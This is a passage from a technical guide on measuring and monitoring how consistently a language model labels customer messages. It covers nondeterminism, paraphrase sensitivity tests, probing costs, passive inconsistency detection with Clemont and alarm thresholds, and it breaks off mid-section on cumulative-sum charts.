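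A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to compare the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. If a judge's verdicts are split 14% to 86%, two runs will disagree 24% of the time. These figures are probably higher than they would be for a monitor, because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and randomized their order, so the figures include the effect of position. Replacing the instruction with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. It took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

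None of these studies asked a judge whether two answers mean the same thing, so they are only indirect evidence about a monitor. The company could have staff label a few hundred pairs of drafts and then give the judge each pair in both orders. It should include some pairs of identical drafts, because any difference the judge reports between them must be an error.

### Why the same input gives different answers

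Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the softmax probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is by dividing every raw score $z_i$ by $T$ first:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding.

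Greedy decoding on a shared server often produces different texts for the same prompt, although in theory it should always produce the same one. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

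The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1 but $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number.

The reply to our complaint can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the busier the server is, the larger the batch. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab found that the common explanation, that the many processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause, because the calculations that produce a model's answer normally use a fixed order for a given set of requests.

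Rounding changes the scores only slightly, so it matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 change significantly. As with typing errors, messages with a confidence near the cutoff are the most likely to flip. In a long answer, one changed token also affects everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this is a particular problem for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the chain of thought. It also found that the number and version of the graphics chips can change the output.

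Short answers also vary when the same request is repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of their 25 judges at temperature zero. Across the 98 combinations of judge and task, agreement between answers to identical requests ranged from 63% to 100%, and it reached 99% in only a third of the combinations.

A company that runs its own model can remove the effect of batch size by using software that always adds in the same order. With such software, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. It is slower, though, and in a separate test 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that rents a model usually can't do this. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted models come with no guarantee of identical answers, and it quotes a warning about this from Anthropic's documentation. With some models, the operator can't even choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated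 Test Cases* (2025) gives GPT-5 as an example, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the setting.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same answer to several paraphrases, and assumes that greedy decoding "removes sampling noise entirely". But a rented model's answers can still vary with server load, so the score would combine that effect with the effect of rewording.

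Lowering the temperature can also make small changes look larger. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.52 to 0.48. At temperature 1, the share of "urgent" answers falls by 4 points. At zero, the label changes from "urgent" every time to "not urgent" every time. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to zero triples the variance of an estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. Those numbers fit a test in which the questions' probabilities of a "true" answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because temperature zero pushes each probability to 0 or 1. An operator should test at the temperature the service uses, since that is the setting customers get.

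### Measuring the noise first

Because the noise can't be switched off, the operator has to measure it by sending some messages again without changing them. Suppose the company picks 200 complaints at random. It sends 100 of them twice, unchanged, and the two replies disagree in 8 cases. For the other 100, it sends the original and a reworded copy, and the replies disagree in 14 cases. If rewording made no difference, both groups would share one disagreement rate, which we would estimate at 22 out of 200, or 11%. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

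$$z = \frac{0.14 - 0.08}{\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.4.$$

A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so these results don't establish that rewording has an effect. They don't show that it is harmless either, because the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to +15 points.

With 80 disagreements in 1,000 unchanged pairs and 140 in 1,000 reworded pairs, the rates are still 8% and 14%, but $z$ is about 4.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 55,000 times. The true difference is probably between 3 and 9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 14%, the company needs about 425 pairs of each kind.

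An operator who skipped the unchanged pairs would report that rewording changes 14% of replies, when it accounts for only about 6 of those 14 percentage points. The operator should send both kinds of pair at the same time and in random order. If the unchanged pairs were sent at night and the reworded ones at noon, a busier server could cause part of the difference. The same judge model should also compare the replies in both kinds of pair, so that its random errors raise both rates.

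Subtracting the baseline works poorly when the baseline is very noisy. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, both directly and through an agent harness, which is software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. On coherence, agreement between repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4% in the harness, and agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between these two rates, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less consistent on both measures. The researchers therefore don't interpret results where repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

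For category swaps, a paraphrase is a useful second baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends one that changes about as much of the text as the swap does. Suppose replies disagree in 8% of pairs with identical prompts, 14% of pairs where one prompt is paraphrased and 14% of pairs where one prompt has a different first name. The model is then sensitive to small changes in wording, but there is no evidence that it treats names differently from other words.

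### Comparing whole sets of answers

Counting disagreements forces every pair of replies into "same" or "different". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test that uses degrees of similarity instead. It applies to one message at a time and needs only black-box access:

1. Send the original message $k$ times and the perturbed message $k$ times.
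2. Compute the similarity of every pair of answers to the original. With $k = 20$, there are 190 pairs.
3. Compute the similarity of every answer to the original with every answer to the perturbed message, which gives 400 pairs.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. This distance, $\omega$, is the effect size.
5. Mix all 40 answers together, divide them at random into two groups of 20, and calculate $\omega$ again. Repeat this $B$ times.

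If the perturbation has no effect, it shouldn't matter which message an answer came from, so the real $\omega$ should look like the shuffled ones. If $c$ of the $B$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

A small p-value means that a random division would rarely separate the answers this much. The shuffles use existing answers, so they require no extra queries.

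Testing many perturbations makes false alarms more likely. With 20 harmless perturbations and a limit of 0.05, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64% if the tests are independent. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of perturbations. For 50 perturbations, the limit becomes 0.001, and the operator needs at least 999 shuffles for the formula to give a p-value that small.

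In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without a role instruction, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. The table shows the effect sizes for three of the nine models and any p-values below 0.05.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 (p < 0.01) |
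| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.14 |

The two GPT models mostly behaved as expected, while Gemma's answers shifted only for three medical roles. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust. However, they don't appear to have applied their own correction for multiple tests to the p-values. With eight roles, the significance threshold would be about 0.006, and only GPT-4's result for the comedian certainly falls below it.

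The effect sizes are also hard to interpret alone. Most are near 0.2 even where the test detected no effect, because two small samples always differ somewhat. An operator could subtract the average $\omega$ across the shuffles from each effect size, so that a result near zero would mean no detectable effect.

The results also depend on the embedding. In a repeat of the experiment, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all four did with each of three other embeddings. Rauba and colleagues emphasize that the comedian and the child usually produced the largest shifts, but an operator testing whether "Act as a doctor" changes the answers would get opposite results from different embeddings. The researchers also don't state how many answers they sampled for each message, a number that strongly affects what the test can detect.

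The test can also miss a real change. Suppose the original complaint produces an offer of a refund in half of the runs and a refusal in the other half, while the reworded complaint always produces an offer. Two answers to the original agree half of the time, and so do an answer to the original and an answer to the reworded complaint. The two sets of similarities look alike, so the test detects no change, even though the rewording has eliminated every refusal.

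The operator can fix this by also comparing the answers to the reworded message with each other. Bellibatlu and colleagues do something similar by repeating both wordings. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of answer $k$ for the original and the reworded message, then agreement between the two messages is lower than the average agreement within them by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

This is zero only if all the shares are equal. In the refund example, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.25$, so the change is easy to detect.

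### Whether rigid scoring creates the sensitivity

Some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the way programs score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions that differed, for example, in whether they asked for letters or numbers. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, such as searching for an expected format or checking which option the model gave the highest probability. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

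On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. An accuracy of 25% is about what guessing would achieve with four options, and changing the instructions is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of science. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

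Rules cause this problem only when they are rigid. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The paper's main example has an error. It gives a range of 17 points for Gemma's accuracy with the judge, but 12 results with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit the reported standard deviation.

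The same paper provides the best evidence against the broader claim that models are robust to rewording. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and only 52% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond were. Rigid matching can't explain this inconsistency, because people had read the answers. Hua and colleagues interpret the figures as high agreement, but on ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong even though Gemma's average accuracy barely moved.

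These figures aren't flip rates. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the usual result for its question, only 73% of questions would have 12 matching results. Hua and colleagues also didn't repeat any instructions unchanged, so sampling noise may account for some of the changes. *JudgeSense* avoids both problems because its judges choose from a few fixed labels and the researchers subtract each judge's disagreement with itself. Even after that subtraction, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

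Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the questions, so their results don't contradict the losses that Romanou and colleagues found when they put typing errors in the questions.

An unreadable answer can be a failure in a running service even when the model has classified the message correctly. If the sorting software expects "U" and the model outputs "This is urgent", the customer may end up in the slow queue. Bellibatlu and colleagues record unreadable answers separately from changed verdicts, and one Claude Sonnet judge produced them in 22% of cases on one task. Our operator should also record them separately, because unreadable labels can be fixed by changing the software or the output format, while a changed label suggests a problem with the model.

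## How can a monitor keep up with live traffic?

If our company sends the model 20 variants of each of its 100,000 daily messages, it makes 2 million extra calls a day. Active probing like this costs little with a cheap model, but delays and rate limits are harder to avoid. Most operators will therefore have to probe only part of their traffic, and each way of doing so leaves some failures undetected.

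### What the calls cost

Assume that each call uses 300 input tokens, most of them instructions, and 20 output tokens. Leaving out discounts for repeated input, OpenAI calculates the charge as

$$\text{charge} = \frac{\text{input tokens}}{10^6} \times \text{input rate} + \frac{\text{output tokens}}{10^6} \times \text{output rate}.$$

In October 2026, CostBench, a website that tracks software prices, listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The 2 million calls use 600 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens, so they cost $60 + $20 = $80 a day. The table applies the same calculation to other models on the list.

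| Model | Sorting the messages | 20 variants of every message | 20 variants of a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $4 | $80 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $8.40 | $168 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $31.50 | $630 | $6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $160 | $3,200 | $32 |

The price of GPT-5.6 Sol is promotional, and OpenAI guarantees it only until November 21, 2026.

These figures are for a model that doesn't reason before it answers. Providers bill reasoning as output, so 500 tokens of reasoning per call would raise the cost of probing every message with GPT-6 Luna from $80 to $580 a day. Free-text replies also cost more than labels. The test by Rauba and colleagues needs 40 calls to examine one perturbation if it uses 20 answers to each version of a message.

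### How long the probes take

The BERT case study gives a rough idea of the time involved. Levy and colleagues report just under 36 minutes for word substitutions and 615 to 660 minutes for typing errors. The word-substitution time covers all 1,821 sentences, or about 1.2 seconds per sentence. The preprint doesn't explicitly say whether the typing-error time does too, but if so, each sentence took 20 to 22 seconds.

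At these speeds, one graphics card would need 33 hours to test a day's 100,000 messages with word substitutions, so it would fall further behind every day. Testing them with typing errors would take 23 to 25 days. A 1% sample would take about 20 minutes with word substitutions and about six hours with typing errors.

A chat model accessed through a provider's API would usually be slower than BERT. BERT is small and produces a label in a single pass, and the researchers could process many copies at once on their own GPU. A large chat model does far more arithmetic per token and needs another pass for each token it writes. Each request also travels over the internet and may wait for a shared server. If each call takes one second, sending 1,000 copies one after another takes almost 17 minutes.

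Sending calls in parallel helps until the operator reaches the provider's rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute. Two million calls a day average about 1,400 requests and 444,000 tokens a minute. If a tenth of the day's messages arrive in the busiest hour, that hour averages more than 3,300 requests a minute. An account limited to 2,000 would then fall behind, and if customers' messages count toward the same limit, the provider might reject some of them. The company's software should send customers' messages first and hold the probes until there is spare capacity.

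### Sampling the traffic

Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the number of calls. With a budget of 20,000 calls, the company could send 20 variants of each of 1,000 messages or one variant of each of 20,000 messages. Suppose 3% of messages always flip and the rest never do. The margin of error for the service's flip rate is then about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 messages and 0.24 points with 20,000. The second option gives the better estimate for the service, but it provides little information about any single message.

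A sample can't protect customers whose messages aren't in it. If the company probes 1% of messages, our misspelt complaint about the double charge has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The sample may also miss rare types of message entirely. If 20 customers a day report a stolen card, a 1% sample will include at least one of their reports on only 18% of days.

The company could instead probe every message where a mistake would be serious. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) recommend working out which inputs and outputs could cause the system to fail its requirements and monitoring only those, since monitoring everything is likely to be expensive. For example, the company might probe every message from customers who choose "stolen card" or "medicine" on the contact form. But it would then miss a message that mentions an overdose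 under "delivery problems".

Probing messages with confidence scores near the cutoff finds more flips per call, but it misses messages where the model is confident and still unstable. Suppose 5,000 messages a day have a confidence between 0.3 and 0.7. The company sends one variant of each, and 500 flip. It also sends one variant of each message in a 1% sample of the other 95,000, and 10 out of 950 flip. Each sampled message represents 100 others like it, so the estimated total is

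$$500 + 10 \times 100 = 1{,}500 \text{ flips, or } 1.5\% \text{ of messages}.$$

Two-thirds of these flips come from messages with confident answers, so a company that probed only messages near the cutoff would miss them. Pooling the results without weights gives 510 flips in 5,950 messages, or 8.6%, which is almost six times too high. This approach also requires confidence scores, which many newer models don't return.

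### Stopping once the result is clear

Twenty variants aren't enough to show whether a particular message is unstable, because a message with a flip rate of 10% has a 12% chance of producing no flips. To distinguish a flip rate of 10% from one of 2%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, a test with a fixed number of variants needs 89, though for many messages the result will be clear after far fewer.

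The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, checks the evidence after every variant. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each result adds the logarithm of its probability at a flip rate of 10% divided by its probability at 2%:

$$\text{flip: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} = +1.609, \qquad \text{no flip: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} = -0.085.$$

For error rates of about 5%, the operator stops when the score reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944$ or $-2.944$. A high score means that the message is unstable, and a low score means that it is steady. In practice, this gives a simple rule:

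| Verdict | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Unstable | 2 flips within 5 variants, 3 within 25, or 4 within 45 |
| Steady | No flips in 35 variants, only 1 in 55, or only 2 in 75 |

On average, the test needs about 54 variants when the true flip rate is 2% and about 38 when it is 10%. It needs 35 for a message that never flips, which is 61% fewer than the fixed test needs.

Stopping early gives the operator a verdict instead of a precise PLR. A message with no flips in 35 variants could still have a flip rate of 8%. If the first two variants flip, the test stops with an apparent flip rate of 100%, which is probably much too high, so averaging these rates across messages would give a misleading figure for the service. The variants also have to come in random order, because if the paraphrases always come first, the test may classify a message as steady before trying any typing errors.

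### Probing after the answer

Running probes after the model has answered adds no delay for customers, so the probes can go through OpenAI's Batch API, which takes up to 24 hours and charges half the standard price. Probing every message with GPT-6 Luna would then cost $40 a day instead of $80. Flex processing is also cheaper than the standard service, but it is slower and sometimes unavailable.

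The disadvantage is that the company can't correct a label before acting on it. By the time the batch results show that the label on the double-charge complaint is unstable, the customer may have spent a day in the slow queue. For a few high-stakes messages, the company could send five variants at once and wait for the answers before choosing a queue, which would typically add only a second or two.

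Delayed probes should include an unchanged copy of the original message. The provider may have updated the model since the customer wrote, or the batch service may use different hardware. If the unchanged copy also gets a new label, the company can't attribute the change to the perturbation.

### Using a fixed probe set

A fixed probe set is much cheaper. If the company stores 500 messages with 10 variants each and sends them all once a day, the 5,500 calls cost about $0.22 a day with GPT-6 Luna. Small changes in the model are also easier to detect than with live messages, because the mix of easy and difficult messages stays the same.

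But a fixed set can't reveal problems with messages unlike those in it. If a failed software update brings thousands of complaints of a new kind, the score will stay the same however badly the model handles them. The score can also overstate how well the model performs if engineers keep adjusting the model's instructions until it handles the stored messages correctly. The company can guard against this by hiding some of the messages from the engineers.

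It makes sense to combine a fixed set with a small random sample of live messages. If the live flip rate rises while the fixed set's results stay the same, the likely cause is a change in what customers write.

### Finding inconsistent answers in ordinary traffic

Passive monitoring requires no extra calls to the sorting model. Gupta and colleagues built a tool for it called Clemont, which stores every input with its output. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for similar past inputs that received a different output. For a new message $x_{n+1}$ with answer $z_{n+1}$, it returns the set

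$$M = \{(x_i, z_i) : i \le n,\; d_X(x_{n+1}, x_i) \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; d_Z(z_{n+1}, z_i) > \delta\}.$$

The distances and limits are the same as in the definition of runtime robustness, and the operator chooses $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. If the set isn't empty, Clemont raises an alarm and shows the conflicting cases to a person. For example, if the model labels one customer's "I was charged twice" as "urgent" and another's "I got charged twice" as "not urgent", Clemont raises the alarm when the second message arrives.

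Gupta and colleagues prove that a single alarm shows a classifier isn't robust over all possible inputs. The classifier may still not be robust if the monitor raises no alarms.

An alarm is useful because it identifies two real messages that the company can compare. It also proves that the classifier has a conflicting pair, but that is less useful than it sounds, since almost any classifier has such pairs near the boundary between its labels.

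The theorem also assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, which a rented language model may not do. Sampling noise could then cause an alarm. The operator can estimate this noise at no extra cost from exact duplicates in the traffic. If 1,000 pairs of customers send identical messages such as "Where is my order?" and 20 pairs get different labels, the operator should expect noise to cause at least occasional disagreements between similar messages too.

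### Searching the stored messages

Clemont has to find neighbors quickly even though its collection grows with every input. The simplest method, brute force, compares each new input with every stored one, so doubling the collection doubles the work.

A k-d tree repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so the search can skip regions that are too far away. This works well only when a few numbers describe each input. With $n$ stored inputs of $d$ numbers each, the main part of the search time grows in proportion to $d \cdot n^{1-1/d}$. For a million inputs, $n^{1-1/d}$ is 10,000 when $d = 3$ but about 965,000 when $d = 384$, so the search skips almost nothing.

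Sorting-based search gives every input a single number, chosen so that inputs whose numbers differ by more than $\epsilon$ are also more than $\epsilon$ apart. The program keeps these numbers in order, skips earlier inputs whose numbers differ from the new input's by more than $\epsilon$, and compares the new input with each of the rest. Gupta and colleagues also developed a method that divides the space into cells of width $\epsilon$ and records the occupied ones in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure for storing yes-or-no information. It then checks only the new input's cell and the adjacent ones.

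K-d trees and sorting-based search are normally designed for a fixed collection. Clemont therefore puts new inputs in a small buffer, which it searches by brute force, and rebuilds the main index whenever the buffer fills.

The table shows the average time per input in some of their tests, in milliseconds.

| Data | Inputs | Numbers per input | Brute force | k-d tree | Sorting-based search | Decision diagram |
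|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 48,800 | 15 | 0.69 | 1.21 | – | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-10-C (small images, as embeddings) | 20,000 | 384 | 2.36 | 83.75 | 12.75 | – |
| ImageNet (photographs, as embeddings) | 10,000 | 384 | 32.78 | 200 | 60.25 | – |
| ImageNet (as pixels) | 10,000 | 150,500 | 260 | 7,730 | – | – |

Brute force was fastest in all four tests, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the small number of inputs. These tests ran on laptops with 8 GB of memory, except the one on ImageNet pixels, which used about 64 GB. The researchers also ran the monitors on 10.5 million physics records with invented outputs. The decision diagram was fastest on these when each record had few numbers and $\epsilon$ was large. But those records had only 12 or 24 numbers each, far fewer than a typical text embedding.

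### What Clemont would need for text

Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on images and tabular data, but not on text. They propose future work on spam filters, where a monitor would warn when similar texts get different verdicts. Our sorting service is similar, but several problems would have to be solved before Clemont could monitor it.

The company would need an embedding model to measure the distance between messages. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that embedding models differ in which texts they place close together, especially in specialized fields. A general model might place "I took too much vitamin C" near "I took too much insulin", and the monitor would then raise an alarm even though both labels were correct. To choose $\epsilon$, staff could judge pairs of messages at various distances and find the distance at which many pairs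 start to need different labels.

With a small $\epsilon$, the monitor may miss the worst failures. When Gupta and colleagues corrupted images more severely, the monitor usually reported fewer violations. They suspect that the damaged images were so far from the originals that the monitor no longer compared the two. The same could happen with a badly misspelt complaint, the kind of message the model is most likely to get wrong.

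A server could probably search the stored messages fast enough to keep up with live traffic. At 100,000 messages a day, the company would have 3 million after a month. In the CIFAR-10-C test, brute-force search took 2.36 milliseconds with an average of about 10,000 stored images. If the time grows in proportion to the collection, each message would take about 0.7 seconds, or almost 20 hours of computing per day. One laptop would fall behind at busy times. The estimate is rough because the test on ImageNet embeddings took 14 times as long with half as many images. Approximate search would be faster, but it could miss some conflicts or report false ones.

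The company would also have to count how many comparisons the monitor makes. A day without alarms is reassuring if the monitor compared 10,000 pairs of similar messages, but not if it found only five pairs to compare. "30 conflicts in 1,000 close pairs" is therefore a better report than "30 alarms". This rate covers only messages that resemble earlier ones, so an unusual complaint still needs active probing.

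Staff may not be able to review every conflict. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the monitor reported violations for 55.4% of inputs with one ordinary model and 40.6% with a version trained to be fairer. At the lower rate, our company would get more than 40,000 alarms a day.

### Personal data in the probes

Customer messages contain names, addresses, order numbers and sometimes health information. With 20 variants of a message, the provider receives this information 21 times. If a second company's model writes the paraphrases or judges the replies, that company receives it too. The operator should check that its contracts, its privacy notice and the law allow this extra use, and that deleting a customer's message also deletes all its variants.

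Some companies have to keep data within a particular region. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing with eligible models released since March 5, 2026, which would raise the cost of probing every message from $80 to $88 a day.

Replacing personal details with invented ones before probing reduces the privacy risk, but it is also a category swap and may change the model's label. If "Aisha" becomes "Emily" and the order number changes, the company should first have the model label the edited message, then compare the variants' labels with that one. Otherwise the company may blame a typing error for a change that the new name caused.

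Passive monitoring stores messages for longer, though it doesn't send them to the sorting model again. Gupta and colleagues note that a monitor for group fairness, which compares averages between groups, can keep a few statistics and discard individual decisions, while Clemont has to keep all past decisions. Storing embeddings instead of text doesn't make the data anonymous, because someone can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from its embedding.

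Deleting everything quickly makes it harder to study failures the monitor missed, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise operators to keep logs. A reasonable compromise is to store full messages for a short, fixed period and keep only the flip counts after that.

### Models that use tools

Probing is riskier when the model can take actions. If our company lets the model issue refunds, sending 20 variants of the complaint about the double charge could trigger 20 extra refunds. The model could also email the customer 20 times, or cancel the wrong order because a typing error changed the order number.

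The company should therefore run probes with simulated tools. When the model requests a refund, a stand-in program records the order number and amount and returns a realistic confirmation without moving any money. The company can then compare the recorded requests across variants. If the model requests a $30 refund for one variant and $300 for another, that counts as a flip even if its written replies are almost identical.

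Tools that only read information can also cause trouble. Thousands of account lookups may slow down a database or trigger a security lock. OpenAI lists web searches at $10 per 1,000 calls. At 2 million probes a day, one search per probe would add $20,000 to the daily bill, which is 250 times the cost of the tokens with GPT-6 Luna.

Simulated tools can't show everything that would happen in the real service. If the model looks up an order for the original message, the company can save the result and reuse it for the variants. But a misspelt variant may lead the model to look up a different order, which has no saved result. The company can stop there and record the different lookup as a flip, but it won't learn whether the model would have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

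Probes also need to run in separate sessions. Otherwise, if the model has access to earlier conversations, a perturbed message could enter the customer's history and influence later replies. The company's software should label each probe in its records so that a passive monitor doesn't count it as a customer's message. The label shouldn't appear in the text sent to the model, which might respond differently to a message marked as a test.

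## When should a change in the scores raise an alarm?

The score for one message and the flip rate for the whole service need separate alarm rules. The company decides thousands of times a day whether to flag a message, with little evidence each time. It also checks every day whether the service as a whole has changed, and repeating that check makes false alarms hard to avoid.

### Flagging one message

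Suppose the company sends 20 variants of a message and flags the message if the share that keep the original label is below a threshold $\lambda$. If it guesses the threshold, it won't know how often it will flag messages that the model handled correctly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set such thresholds with conformal risk control. The operator collects $n$ acceptable cases and chooses the highest threshold for which

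$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of the acceptable cases that the threshold would flag, and $\epsilon$ is the target false alarm rate. If the threshold flags $k$ of these cases, the left side is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. The formula therefore counts one extra false alarm, to allow for the next message.

Say staff confirm that the model labeled 200 messages correctly. With a target of 5%, the company needs

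$$\frac{k+1}{201} \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; k \le 9.05,$$

so the threshold may flag at most 9 of the 200. The company can sort the 200 scores, set the threshold at the tenth-lowest and flag anything below it. With 20 variants, scores move in steps of 5 points, so many of them tie. If 7 messages score below 85% and 15 score below 90%, the threshold has to be 85%.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 200 messages that the company might have drawn. With the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, the actual rate is above 5% for about 45% of such sets. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 90% confidence, an exact binomial calculation allows only 5 flags among the 200, so the monitor will miss more errors.

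Both versions assume that new messages resemble the calibration messages. If a failed software update changes what customers write about, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Xie points out that after such a change, an operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B solved step by step. A separate verifier model scored each step, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score below the threshold. They compared this monitor with e-valuators, sequential tests that accumulate evidence over the steps. The simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. The e-valuators caught more of them, but much later.

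The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. When the researchers replaced the verifier with the model's own token probabilities, the monitors caught about half of the wrong solutions at a false alarm target near 30%, compared with more than 90% with the verifier. Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, while the verifier has to process every step.

Schirmer and colleagues did not test perturbation scores. The calibration formula works with any score, so it would still control false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches errors. To measure how many it catches, the company would also need to collect messages that the model labeled wrongly and count how many score below the threshold.

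The company could instead use that second set to limit missed errors. If it has 200 wrongly labeled messages and wants to miss at most 5% of such errors, it can choose the lowest threshold that leaves no more than 9 of them unflagged. This may suit reports of an overdose, where a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check. It also causes more false alarms, and there can be very many if the score separates right and wrong labels poorly.

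### Why most alarms can be false

A 5% false alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct. Suppose the model labels 2% of the 100,000 daily messages wrongly, and the monitor catches 60% of these errors:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Right label | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,100 |

Only 1,200 of the 6,100 alarms, or about 20%, are correct, and the monitor misses 800 errors. At one minute per alarm, checking them all takes about 100 hours of work a day.

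The alarms still help staff find errors. If staff read 6,100 messages at random instead of the 6,100 flagged ones, they would find about 122 wrong labels instead of 1,200. Whether finding ten times as many errors is worth the work depends on how much harm an error does.

The same monitor's alarms are more often correct where errors are more common. If 10% of labels were wrong, 6,000 of 10,500 alarms would be correct, or 57%. The company could therefore review alarms only for the types of message that the model often gets wrong. It could also lower the threshold. With 2% of labels wrong, if this cut false alarms to 1% and the monitor still caught 40% of the errors, 800 of 1,780 alarms would be correct.

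### Why daily testing goes wrong

To watch the whole service, the company might compare each day's flip rate with its normal value and raise an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, this will cause a false alarm about every 20 days. The chance of at least one in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

Testing more often causes more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a significance test to a rolling window of scores after every new observation. Li used each of two public datasets to build 60 streams in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from the first dataset and 67% from the second. When Li introduced a change into streams from the first dataset, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

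A stricter limit reduces false alarms but makes the test slow to detect small changes, because the test uses only one day's scores at a time. Ten slightly bad days in a row are strong evidence of a problem, even if no single day stands out.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up these small daily excesses. Suppose the company sends one variant of each of 100 randomly chosen messages a day. The normal flip rate is 4%, and the company wants to know if it rises to 8%. Halfway between these is 6 flips a day, so the chart adds the number of flips $x_t$, subtracts 6, and never lets the total go below zero:

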